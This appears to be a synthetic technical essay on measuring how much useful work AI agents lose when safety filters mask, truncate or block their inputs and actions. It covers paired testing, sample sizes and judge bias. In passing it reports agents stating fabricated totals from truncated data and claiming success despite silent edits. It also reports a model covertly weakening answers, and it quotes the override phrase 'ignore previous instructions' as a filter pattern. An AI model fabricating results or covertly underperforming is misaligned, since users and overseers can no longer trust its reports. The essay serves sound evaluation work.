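# Measuring the utility lost when safety filters edit the outputs of AI agents

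## How filters edit an agent's work, and what can be lost

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task with tools, such as a file system, a database or an email account, and chooses its own next step instead of following a fixed script. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes how an agent plans, acts, looks at the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. Companies that deploy agents usually add automatic safeguards, many of which alter the agent's work by masking a customer's name, stripping a link, cutting an answer short or stopping a command. An *editing filter* is any safeguard that changes, removes or cuts off part of what an agent reads, writes or does. Blocking an action counts as removing it.

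When a filter edits something harmless, or something the task depends on, the agent may produce code that fails, a report without its references, or nothing at all. That loss is measurable, but the filters also guard against real harms. Agents read unvetted material, and an attacker can hide instructions in it, a technique called prompt injection. GitHub's *Under the hood*, which explains the security design of a product that runs agents on code repositories, describes the main cases. A hijacked agent could look up passwords and access keys and post them in public, flood a project with pointless requests, or plant objectionable links. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a leak that needs no attacker, in which an ordinary debugging command prints an access key and the key is then sent to the company that hosts the model with every later turn of the conversation.

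### Where a filter can act

In an invented example, a web shop's support agent receives a ticket: "Dana Reyes (dana.reyes@example.com) says her invoice shows the wrong tax rate. Find the cause, fix it and write up what happened." The agent looks up Dana's account in the customer database, finds that the shop still uses last year's rate for her country, corrects one line in a settings file, and writes a short report with links to the ticket and the tax authority's page.

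The ticket is the *input*, and a filter can rewrite it before the model reads it. The agent then writes a database query, which is a *tool call*. A filter can inspect, change or refuse the query before the database runs it. The returned rows are the *tool result*, and a filter can mask or shorten them before they reach the model. The correction to the settings file is also a tool call, but unlike the query it has lasting effects. During the task the agent builds up *memory*, which consists of the conversation so far and any notes it keeps for later sessions. An edit to the ticket stays in that memory for the rest of the task. The report is the *final output*, and a filter may remove one of its links.

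Products differ in how many of these points they cover, so a figure for the utility lost to a filter is hard to interpret without knowing which points the filter checked. LangChain's *PIIMiddleware*, a component that developers can add to an agent to detect personal data, checks only the user's messages by default and has separate settings for checking the model's answers and tool results. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that gives the final answer. The checks on Anthropic's strongest public models are much broader, covering memory, files and search results as well as the latest message. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

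### Kinds of edit

Six kinds of edit cover most of what filters do. In the ticket task they might look like this:

| Edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Masking | `dana.reyes@example.com` becomes `[EMAIL]` |
| Pseudonymisation | Dana becomes `[PERSON_1]` everywhere, and the system can restore her name later |
| Deletion | The link to the tax authority disappears from the report |
| Truncation | The query finds 400 rows and the agent receives the first 100 |
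| Switch to a weaker model | A less capable model takes over and writes the fix |
| Blocked action | The command that would change the settings file does not run |

A *placeholder* is the marker or stand-in that replaces the original string, and its design affects what the agent can still do. Plain masking turns every email address in the database into the same `[EMAIL]`, so the agent can no longer tell two customers apart, whereas pseudonymisation keeps them distinct. *Redacting Personal Data*, a 2026 comparison of redaction designs, describes numbered placeholders that stay consistent and that the service can map back to the real values. LangChain also documents a version for agents in which the model sees only a coded stand-in for a social security number and writes it into its tool call. The software swaps the real number back in before the tool runs, so the lookup still works.

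Real pipelines combine several kinds of filter. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, its agent product shortens very long input, rewrites HTML tags and replaces links to unapproved sites before the agent reads anything. After the agent finishes, the pipeline removes secrets from its output, and a separate check can stop the whole run before any change takes effect.

A *classifier*, a program that sorts text into permitted and forbidden, can also cut off the model's own answer partway through. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard the fragment. If they have set up a fallback, another model answers the request instead. In Anthropic's apps, the weaker fallback model stays in place for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. One mistaken flag early in a long task can therefore lower the quality of all the work that follows.

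### Why silent edits are harder to notice

An agent can see some of these edits and not others. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, the manual for a library of filters, documents both cases for a tool call. If the filter blocks the call, the agent receives a refusal message instead of the result, and can explain the problem or try another permitted approach. If the filter replaces the call's arguments, the tool runs with the new arguments but the message history keeps the old ones, so the agent's record shows arguments that the tool never used.

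Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested how much this difference matters. They gave four models tasks with real files and databases and interfered with one tool at a fixed point, varying only what it returned. When the tool returned a plausible but incomplete result, the agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 35.2% of runs. They did so in 19.8% of runs when the result was valid but empty, and in 16.0% when the tool returned an explicit statement that the data were unavailable. The agents also reached the right answer more often with the explicit statement than with the incomplete result (60.5% against 42.0%). In one case, an agent received half of the rows, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true total was $48,750.

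The paper attributes this to agents accepting the damaged result when they first see it. In 91% of the runs with partial or garbled data, the agent repeated the affected call at most once. Telling the agents never to invent a value did not help with truncated results, since an agent that has not noticed a gap has no reason to report one. The study simulated tool faults rather than safety filters, and none of the four models was the strongest of its day, so the exact rates may not carry over. But an agent that receives 100 of 400 rows is in the same position whether a fault or a filter removed the rest.

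Agents accept wrong values almost as readily as missing ones. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models. Agents treated a result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a well-formed wrong value. The second figure somewhat overstates how well agents detect wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which nothing had gone wrong. Telling agents to check every result made no measurable difference, although Kraishan tested this on only one pair of models.

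Marking the edit does not always solve the problem. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents that received a warning about a faulty result still gave wrong answers 70.1% of the time. A short instruction that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%. The agents had registered the warning, and many mentioned it, but by default they still gave a number.

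The damage then reaches whoever reads the agent's report. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited 15 scientific databases that agents use and described how the damage grows. For example, a service returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent writes about "the records" as if it had all of them. They observed that their agent generally disclosed open failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't disclose silent ones.

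People miss silent edits too. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI systems, without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page safety document and estimated that it affected roughly 0.03% of traffic. After a day of criticism, the company made the safeguard visible.

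*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's original reasoning for making the safeguard invisible, which has some merit. Users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. An invisible one can be narrower and so produce fewer false alarms. Anthropic nevertheless called its choice "the wrong tradeoff". An invisible safeguard also makes lost utility harder to measure, because refusals can be counted, while a user who receives a weakened answer may simply conclude that the model is not very good.

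### Three sources of loss

The simplest source of loss is *wrong detection*, or a false positive, in which the filter acts on material that its own policy would allow. Pydantic gives an example. Programmers copy a project from GitHub with a command that begins `git clone git@github.com`. An email detector mistakes `git@github.com` for an address and replaces it, so the command no longer runs. Number detectors can make the same kind of mistake. Pydantic's card detector looks for 13 to 19 digits that start with 2 to 6 and pass a standard checksum, but about one in ten random digit strings passes that checksum by chance, so a web shop with long order numbers would lose some of them.

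A filter can also reduce utility by correctly detecting something the task needs. Dana's email address is personal data, so a filter that masks it in the ticket is following its policy, but the agent can no longer find her account. The task fails even though the detector made no mistakes, so counting its mistakes would miss the loss. Better detection cannot fix this, but a narrower policy could, as could a placeholder that the system turns back into the real address when the query runs.

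The last source is *damage to format*. Programs and models rely on the format of a string as well as its content. In a settings file written in the common YAML format, square brackets mark a list, so a program reads `contact: [EMAIL]` as a list with one entry and may crash. If a filter replaces the file path `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` with `PATH`, the agent loses the folder and the file type along with the names. Xia and Park's system writes `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf` instead, and it replaces access keys with made-up keys of the same form.

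Xia and Park compared the approaches on 200 synthetic workflow tasks with four models. With the original text, the models completed between 93.5% and 100% of the tasks. Generic redaction cut this to 2.5% for every model. The models completed 20.5% to 38.5% of the tasks with placeholders that named the type of the hidden value, and 89.5% to 100% with the format-preserving stand-ins. They evidently had little need for the real names and keys, as long as they had values in the right format to refer to and the system restored the real ones on the user's own machine.

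The size of the collapse is weaker evidence about everyday work. Four different models had the same 2.5% result, which suggests that nearly every task depended on a string that the generic filter removed. The placeholders that named the type of text removed also came from another tool's rule set, so part of the gap may be due to differences in what each system detected.

### False-positive rate, precision and recall

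Three rates describe how well a filter detects forbidden items. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items on which the filter acts. *Recall* is the share of truly forbidden items that it catches. *Precision* is the share of its actions that are on truly forbidden items. Each rate needs a named unit, because 1% of strings, 1% of answers and 1% of sessions are very different amounts of interference. The unit also matters because a task with many steps gives the filter many chances to err.

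A filter can have high recall and a low false-positive rate and still be wrong most of the times it acts. Suppose the web shop's agents produce 10,000 outputs, 10 of which contain a real secret such as a password, and the filter has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

| | Filter acts | Filter does nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real secret | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| No secret | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
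| Total | 109.4 | 9,890.6 | 10,000 |

On average the filter flags about 109 outputs, and fewer than 10 of them contain a secret. Precision is 9.5 / 109.4, or just under 9%. The cause is the *base rate*, the share of all items that are truly forbidden. Harmless outputs outnumber the others by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them swamps the real finds. With *p* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate:

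precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Perfect recall would raise precision only slightly, to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to about 49%. A test on prepared data can mislead because, by the same formula, the unmodified filter would reach a precision of 99% on a test set in which half the outputs contain secrets.

The filter can still be worth using, because it stops 95% of leaks and a single leaked password may harm the shop more than a hundred needless edits. Developers sometimes knowingly accept false positives. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, for example, explains that the company began with a very broad classifier because a more precise one would have delayed the model's release. The harm from needless edits depends on where they fall. Masking an order number does no harm in a log that nobody reads, but it stops the agent's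 work if the number is in a database query.

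## Comparing the same tasks with the filter on and off

The most direct way to measure what a filter costs is to give an agent the same legitimate tasks twice, once with the filter and once without, and count the tasks whose result changes. Nobody attacks the agent in either condition, so a consistent difference is the price of the filter on ordinary work. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose legitimate tasks that resemble real use, including harmless ones that look suspicious.
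2. Fix the model, the prompts, the tools and the method of grading.
3. Run each task with the filter and without it.
4. Repeat the runs, because an agent can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time.
5. Compare the results task by task.

### Choosing the tasks

A filter's error rate on one kind of text is a poor predictor of its error rate on another. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, replayed the correct tool calls for ready-made agent tasks without running a model, which produced tool results certain to contain no attack. One detector of prompt injection flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30.1% of these harmless tool results. If a single flagged result were enough to stop a task, this detector would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. Another detector gave its highest attack score to the message "Password updated." False-positive rates carried over fairly well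 between two sets of agent tasks, so a public set of agent tasks, unlike a collection of web pages or emails, is a usable substitute when a company has no records of its own agent's work.

The utility lost also depends on the type of work. In *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026), a language model acting as a guard blocked 17% of harmless items in an instruction-following test and 51% in a coding test, where it lowered accuracy by 24.4 points. Another guard blocked nothing in any of the six tests.

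Some harmless tasks should be hard for the filter. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of a request to "kill" a computer process, which a filter that relies on alarming words may block. Such errors are rarer in easy test sets. In *SelfGrader* (2026), the detector Prompt Guard had an average false-positive rate of 0.93% over four sets of harmless prompts, but 2.50% on the one set of prompts that only sound harmful. For the web shop's agent, hard cases might include an order number that passes the checksum for payment cards, or a ticket in which a customer quotes a phishing email. A test with many hard cases will overstate the everyday loss unless it reports them separately or weights them by how often they occur in normal use.

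The comparison also needs tasks that the agent can pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding test, are broken. A task that fails whatever the agent does will fail with and without the filter, so including it makes the measured loss smaller. If 30% of tasks were like that, a loss of 4 percentage points on the working tasks would appear as 2.8 points overall.

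### Keeping everything else the same

Only the filter may differ between the two conditions. Each run needs the same model version, instructions, tools and time limit. Each also needs a fresh copy of the same files and databases, so that changes saved during one run can't affect another.

Companies that host models can change them without notice, which can distort a comparison between runs with the filter on and off. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), some of the conditions ran at least a day apart on a hosted model with no fixed version number, so the paper could not rule out that a change in the model caused part of the difference. Alternating runs with and without the filter over the same period spreads any such change across both conditions.

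The grader should check what the agent achieved rather than what it reported. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the web shop's ticket, a grader would look up the tax rate in the settings file and open the links in the report. This matters especially with filters, because agents often don't notice silent edits and so report success.

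### Four measures

Suppose the web shop tests its filter on 1,000 tasks, with these results:

| | Completed with filter | Failed with filter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed without filter | 770 | 40 | 810 |
| Failed without filter | 20 | 170 | 190 |
| Total | 790 | 210 | 1,000 |

The filter appears to break 40 tasks and fix 20. A fix may be luck, or the filter may have removed something that distracted the agent. With *b* for the number of broken tasks, *c* for the number fixed and *N* for all tasks:

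utility loss = (*b* − *c*) / *N*

Here that is 20 / 1,000, or 2 percentage points, the same as the difference between the two completion rates (81% and 79%). Three further measures describe how the filter behaves:

false-positive rate per decision = edits to harmless material / decisions about harmless material

reach = tasks with at least one edit / all tasks

token overhead = tokens the filter uses / tokens the agent uses without the filter

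Providers measure and bill model use in *tokens*, which are word fragments. This version of token overhead excludes extra work by the agent, such as trying another route after the filter blocks it. If the agent often does such work, its total token use with and without the filter is also worth reporting.

A filter can only break tasks it acts on, so reach is an upper limit on utility loss, apart from noise. Evaluators can get this limit quickly, before grading any answers.

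### A worked case: *The Price of Safety*

Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, applied this design to filters that protect an agent's memory from poisoning, an attack in which someone inserts a false statement that can influence later sessions. Papers on defences against memory poisoning usually report how many attacks the defences stop. Bhowmik measured only the utility lost when the filters were on, without running any attacks.

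Bhowmik used five long conversations from LoCoMo, a public collection of dialogues with questions about them, and cut each to 150 turns. This removed the evidence for most of the original questions, so Bhowmik kept only those whose evidence remained. That left 255 questions per run. 200 were about facts in the conversation, and 55 were about things it did not support, so the agent should decline to answer them. The agent read the conversations turn by turn and saved what seemed worth remembering as short notes. For each question, it retrieved the ten most similar notes and answered from them.

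Bhowmik tested four defences, separately and together, and ran every condition three times:

- *Sanitisation* blocks any turn that matches one of eight patterns for suspicious phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions".
- *Provenance checking* blocks turns that do not come from the user.
- *Anomaly detection* sends each turn to the agent's own model, which labels it benign or suspicious.
- The *reranker* sends each retrieved memory to the same model, which decides whether to keep or drop it.

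The accuracy changes below are for the 200 factual questions. A positive number is a gain, or a negative utility loss.

| Defence | False positives per decision | Change in accuracy, points (95% interval) | Token overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.7 (includes zero) | 0% |
| Provenance checking | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.8 (includes zero) | 0% |
| Anomaly detection | 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%) | +4.7 (+0.4 to +9.1) | 1.5% |
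| Reranker | 169 of 7,650 memories (2.2%) | +0.6 (−2.6 to +3.8) | 3.0% |
| All four | 9 turns (0.4%) and 101 memories (1.3%) | +4.7 (+0.1 to +9.4) | 4.5% |

The reranker dropped only 2.2% of the memories it judged, but 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory. An outside annotator, who did not know how the answers had turned out, examined 50 of the drops, and Bhowmik decided the four that the annotator was unsure about. Only two of the 50 had any justification in the content of the memory. The study still detected no loss of accuracy.

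The error rate rises from 2.2% per memory to 14.9% per question because each question involves ten memories, giving the reranker ten chances to make a mistake. If the mistakes fell at random, about 20% of questions would lose at least one memory. The actual figure is lower because the mistakes were clustered, with some questions losing more than one memory.

Most of the mistakes had no visible effect on the agent's answers. Of the 48 unjustified drops, 22 removed a memory that was irrelevant to the question. The other 26 removed a relevant one, but the agent answered correctly without the reranker and incorrectly with it in only three of those cases. An agent may not need every relevant memory, and it may get a question wrong even when it has them all. If the sample is typical, the 169 drops changed roughly ten of the agent's 765 answers over the three runs from correct to incorrect, or about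 1.3%.

Judged by the majority result of the three runs, four factual questions went from right to wrong with the reranker and six went from wrong to right. The 95% interval is compatible with a true loss of up to 2.6 points. Any loss was therefore too small for this test to detect, but the audit suggests that there was a small one. The same error rate could do much more harm in work that depends on a single memory, such as a customer's delivery address.

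Bhowmik suggests two reasons why the reranker performed poorly. It received each memory as a short fragment, without the question or the turn the memory came from, under a prompt that warned of planted memories. It also evaluated a memory again at every retrieval, so it could wrongly drop the same one repeatedly. On average, it dropped each affected memory 2.4 times. Supplying the question and the original turn might help, but Bhowmik did not test this.

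#### The defence that never fired

Provenance checking could not affect the results of this test because LoCoMo does not record where a turn came from, and the software treated every turn as the user's. Any change in accuracy under this condition was therefore noise, which makes the condition useful as a control.

The noise averaged only 0.8 points, but in one conversation accuracy rose by 9.1 points. That conversation had only 33 factual questions, so the rise amounts to three answers. The agent had saved slightly different memories in different runs, even with the model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses words, set to zero.

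Anomaly detection blocked the same three turns in every run, and accuracy rose by 4.7 points. But blocking a turn changes the memories the agent saves afterwards, so the two conditions answered from different stores of memories. Accuracy can differ by several points between stores even without a filter, so neither a gain nor a loss of this size is good evidence of the filter's effect. Bhowmik therefore does not count the gain as a benefit.

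#### The wrong model

An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker reduced accuracy by 4.4 points, with an interval that just excluded zero. The agent without a filter answered with Google's gemini-3.1-flash-lite, while in the reranker condition OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini both judged the memories and answered the questions.

To separate the effects of the model and the reranker, Bhowmik ran the missing combination, gpt-4o-mini without the reranker. Changing the model alone lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. Adding the reranker lowered it by another 1.5 points, a drop not distinguishable from zero. When both conditions used gemini-3.1-flash-lite, accuracy was slightly higher with the reranker.

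This is the study's most important warning, because no call had failed and every number was plausible. Anyone who tests a filter that comes with its own model, or that switches the agent to a fallback model, could make the same mistake. Bhowmik's software now checks every call and stops the run if one reaches the wrong model. When a test can't avoid a second model, it also needs a run of that model without the filter.

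Bhowmik found other hidden differences. The memory software wrote the current date into its prompts, and two stores built from one conversation on different days agreed on at most 47 of 150 turns. The earlier code also treated a failed call to the filter as an approval, which makes a filter look more harmless than it is.

The study used one small model, one memory system and deliberately simple versions of the defences, so its rates may not apply elsewhere.

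### Why agents need repeated runs

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software repair tasks, running each set-up ten times unchanged. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across set-ups, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove it. So a single run with a filter and a single run without it could easily differ by 3 points even if the filter had no effect.

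Small differences grow as an agent works. In one bug-fixing task, two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

Results on individual tasks vary much more between runs than the average does. One agent solved 52.9% of the repairs at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so more than a third of the tasks had no stable result for a filter to change. In a comparison of single runs, many of the tasks that the filter seemed to have "broken" or "fixed" would be these unstable ones.

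Averaging over repeats reduces this noise. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical amount of variation, detecting a difference of 2 points takes about 9 runs per condition, and detecting 1 point takes 36. This calculation applies to a fixed set of tasks, and repeats do not make that set more representative. Repeated answers to the same question are also not independent, so Bhowmik reduced each question's three results to a majority vote before comparing conditions. Averaging them would also work, and would keep more information about tasks that succeed only sometimes.

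### Paired tests and the number of tasks

In the web shop example, 940 of the 1,000 tasks had the same result with the filter on and off, so they don't help determine whether the filter does more harm than good. *McNemar's test*, a standard method for before-and-after comparisons, uses only the 60 tasks whose results changed. If the filter had no net effect, breaks and fixes would be equally likely. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur by chance a little over 1% of the time, so the loss is probably real.

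The paired 95% interval for the loss runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 points. If the analyst treats the two conditions as unrelated samples, the interval widens to between −1.5 and 5.5 and includes zero, which would hide the loss. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applies the paired test to models compressed to save money, which is statistically the same problem. In the paper's typical case, ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty about 2.2-fold. The researchers also reran an unchanged model on more than 25,000 questions, and 1.3% of the results changed even though the average score barely moved. Changed results alone therefore don't prove that a filter does damage, and the analyst has to compare how many tasks it breaks with how many it fixes.

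The number of tasks should be settled before the test. It depends on the share of tasks whose result changes, *p* = (*b* + *c*) / *N*, and on the net loss to be detected, *d* = (*b* − *c*) / *N*. A common standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect, together with 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the loss if it exists. These correspond to the constants 1.96 and 0.84:

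*N* = (1.96 √*p* + 0.84 √(*p* − *d*²))² / *d*²

If the filter breaks 4% of tasks and fixes 2%, then *p* = 0.06 and *d* = 0.02. The bracketed term is about 0.686. Squaring it and dividing by *d*² = 0.0004 gives about 1,175 tasks, each run with the filter on and off. A simpler formula in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives about 1,170. With 1,000 tasks, the web shop would have had roughly a 73% chance of detecting the loss.

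The answer depends heavily on how many results change in both directions:

| Tasks broken | Tasks fixed | Net loss | Paired tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 2 points | about 390 |
| 4% | 2% | 2 points | about 1,175 |
| 8% | 6% | 2 points | about 2,745 |
| 4% | 3% | 1 point | about 5,490 |
| 10% | 5% | 5 points | about 470 |

The first three rows have the same net loss, but the third needs seven times as many tasks as the first. Repeated runs help because they remove some of the random changes that inflate both columns.

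Without pairing, comparing 81% with 79% would need about 6,275 tasks in each condition. Pairing usually saves fewer tasks when people compare two different models, because those disagree on more tasks. Across 40 such comparisons on a public ranking, Kotawala found that pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. The paper also examined five common sample-size tools and formulas and found that three give a figure for unpaired samples. Users who apply the usual correction for pairing to that figure end up with half the number they need, which in Kotawala's example is 515 questions instead of 1,028.

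All these numbers assume independent tasks. Fifty tickets about one faulty product are closer to one task than to fifty, and Bhowmik's 255 questions came from only five conversations. If each conversation is counted as one unit, no result in that study could have reached the 5% significance level, however large the effect. A company that compares several filters also needs a stricter threshold, since with enough comparisons one filter will look harmful by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows how to combine this stricter threshold with paired tests. For a simple comparison, the software library described in *evalci* (2026) runs the paired tests and switches to an exact calculation when fewer than 25 results have changed.

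Evaluators can run fewer tests by leaving out tasks whose result never varies. Kübler and colleagues ran one model ten times on 12,032 questions and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. Removing these nearly halved the set and kept most of the questions that later revealed damage. Evaluators must still divide the loss by the original number of tasks, or it will look almost twice as large. Filters pose a particular risk because they can break a task that the agent otherwise completes every time, for instance by masking the only address it needs, so it is safer to remove only the tasks that always fail.

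### Checking the judge

Programs can check a settings file or run a test, but reports and answers usually need a person or a language model to grade them. A model that does this is called a *judge*, and it adds its own noise and errors. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a judge graded the same transcripts three times, and the success rates had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 0.95 points. Regrading a fixed set of transcripts shows how much of the variation comes from the judge rather than the agent, without having to run the agent again.

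Averaging can remove random judging errors, but not errors that depend on whether the filter is on. Suppose the agent completes 80% of tasks in both conditions, so the filter does no harm. The judge passes 10% of bad answers in both conditions, but it passes 95% of good answers without the filter and only 90% with it, perhaps because `[EMAIL]` makes a correct report look unfinished. The judged success rates are then 78% without the filter and 74% with it, so a harmless filter appears to reduce the success rate by 4 percentage points.

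*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction. People grade a sample by hand, which reveals the share of good answers that the judge passes (*s*) and the share of bad answers that it rejects (*t*). If the judge passes a share *j* of all answers:

true success rate = (*j* + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1)

In the example, this gives the correct figure of 80% in both conditions. But it requires a separate hand-graded sample for each condition. Using the figures from the unfiltered answers for both would increase the false loss from 4 points to 4.7.

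Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge's accuracy can vary greatly depending on which model wrote the answers. On one set of biology questions, a judge could barely distinguish right from wrong answers by one model but did much better with another's. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. Fiedler did not compare filtered with unfiltered text, but a filter that leaves visible marks could plausibly have a similar effect.

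Bhowmik's check of the judge was practical but limited. The judge came from a different company than the agent's model, a sensible precaution because scores can rise when one model both writes and grades a text, according to *DoGMaTiQ* (2026). It agreed with Bhowmik's own grades on 23 of 24 answers, but with so small a sample, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from 79% to 99.9%. All 24 answers also came from a separate run on a single conversation, so they could not show whether the judge treated filtered answers differently. Simple programs need checking too. Bhowmik's first refusal detector looked for a short list of phrases. An annotator reviewed 52 answers that it had marked as failures and found that 17 were correct refusals worded differently.

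### Common faults and how to recognise them

If a filter causes almost no loss of utility on short, ordinary requests, that may be mainly because the requests are easy. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested a filter that flags an email reply if it is too similar to text the agent has read. With one model, the filter flagged none of 48 simple acknowledgements, but it flagged all 48 replies when users explicitly asked the agent to quote a message. Over all four kinds of request in the test, blocking the flagged replies would have cut the number of completed tasks from 188 to 93. A single overall rate with no breakdown by type of task is a sign that easy requests may be hiding the filter's effect.

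**Unpaired runs** give only two averages, not counts of the tasks that broke and the tasks that were fixed. The averages may also come from different tasks. Without any filter, Bhowmik's agent answered between 48.5% and 80.0% of the factual questions correctly, depending on the conversation, so comparing one conversation with another could show an apparent loss of 30 points even if the filter had no effect.

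Suppose the web shop uses its email detector to sort test items into harmless and forbidden, and then measures the false-positive rate of a filter built on the same detector. The rate will be zero, because every item the detector wrongly flags has already been sorted into the forbidden group. Medical researchers call this *incorporation bias*, as Xiao notes. It shows up as near-perfect agreement between the filter and the labels, even on strings like `git@github.com`. A few dozen labels from people who haven't seen the filter's decisions are enough to reveal it.

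A test that finds no significant loss does not show that the filter caused none, because the test may have been too small or the filter may have hardly acted. *Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent that could send questions to a stronger model, with or without a filter that masked private names. The agent solved 25.0% of repairs with the filter and 24.6% without. But it asked a question in fewer than 5% of runs, so even a filter that ruined every question could not have lowered the solve rate by 5 percentage points. The paper also tested 89 other tasks and notes that a difference of four tasks in a set that size cannot be statistically significant. To reach the 5% level in the exact paired test, at least six results must change, all in the same direction.

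Showing that a filter loses almost no utility requires a *non-inferiority* test. The company first decides what loss it would accept, then checks whether the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below that limit. An *equivalence* test must also rule out an improvement. It needs substantially more items, according to *AltRA-Test* (2026), and is rarely necessary for measuring a filter's effect on utility. Even a non-inferiority test can require many tasks. If 6% of results change and the true loss is zero, showing with 80% power that the loss is below 1 point takes about 3,700 paired tasks. Bhowmik's reranker, whose loss could be as high as 2.6 points, would pass with a limit of 3 points but fail with a limit of 2.

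## Testing what masked names and details cost in text tasks

Evaluators can measure the utility lost to masking by checking how much harmless information remains in the edited text, or how well a model answers questions using that text. Checking the text takes less computation because no agent has to run. But the amount of information left doesn't always show whether the text is still useful for a task, because masking can remove half the facts and leave the one the task needs, or remove only that one.

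### Scoring an edited text

The simplest score is the share of harmless tokens that a filter leaves in place, or one minus the false-positive rate per token. Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) use it in *Surprise Masking*. They note that a wrongly masked token may do no harm in text meant for training a model, but always counts as an error when the text is being cleaned for further use. The score treats all tokens alike, so deleting "kindly" lowers it as much as deleting a delivery date.

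Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026), in *RedacBench*, count statements instead. They collected 514 texts, made up of emails from the energy company Enron, emails from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State, and student essays. They also wrote 187 security policies, some as narrow as keeping instructors' names confidential and some as broad as protecting all strategic plans. For each text they listed the *propositions*, short statements that a reader could infer from it, and marked which policies each one would violate. A language model drafted the 8,053 propositions and their labels, and two people corrected them. After a filter has edited a text under a given policy, another model checks which propositions a reader could still infer. This gives two scores:

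security = sensitive propositions removed / all sensitive propositions

utility = harmless propositions kept / all harmless propositions

In one of the Enron emails, Phillip Allen asks a colleague to help find financing for a 134-unit apartment complex in San Marcos. The data set lists ten propositions for the email. If the policy protects the terms of the financing, four of them are sensitive: that Allen wants a loan without personal guarantees, that the builder will share a financial statement, and two about the idea of using a "forward commitment". The other six are harmless, including the size of the complex, its location and the date the land purchase closes. A crude filter that deletes "forward commitment", "134 unit" and "San Marcos" removes two of the four sensitive propositions and keeps four of the six harmless ones, so its security is 50% and its utility is 67%.

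The example also shows two weaknesses of the method. Two of the propositions overlap, so a single deletion counts twice. The utility score also doesn't depend on the assistant's task. It is 67% both for an assistant that only has to put the closing date in a calendar, which would succeed with this edited email, and for one that has to find lenders near San Marcos, which would fail.

Jeon and colleagues tested eleven language models as filters, with three methods. In *masking*, the filter removes words and phrases that match the policy. In *adversarial redaction*, the model rewrites the whole text so that nothing sensitive can be inferred from it. The third method repeats the rewrite on its own output. These are the averages over the eleven models, with the lowest and highest scores in brackets:

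| Method | Security | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 40.6% (35.9–51.6) | 79.1% (72.8–85.1) |
| One rewrite | 59.2% (46.5–72.3) | 63.3% (48.7–75.2) |
| Two rewrites | 67.2% (57.4–80.9) | 54.2% (37.6–64.8) |

GPT-5-mini with two rewrites had the highest security score, 80.9%, and the lowest utility. It removed more than 60% of the harmless information.

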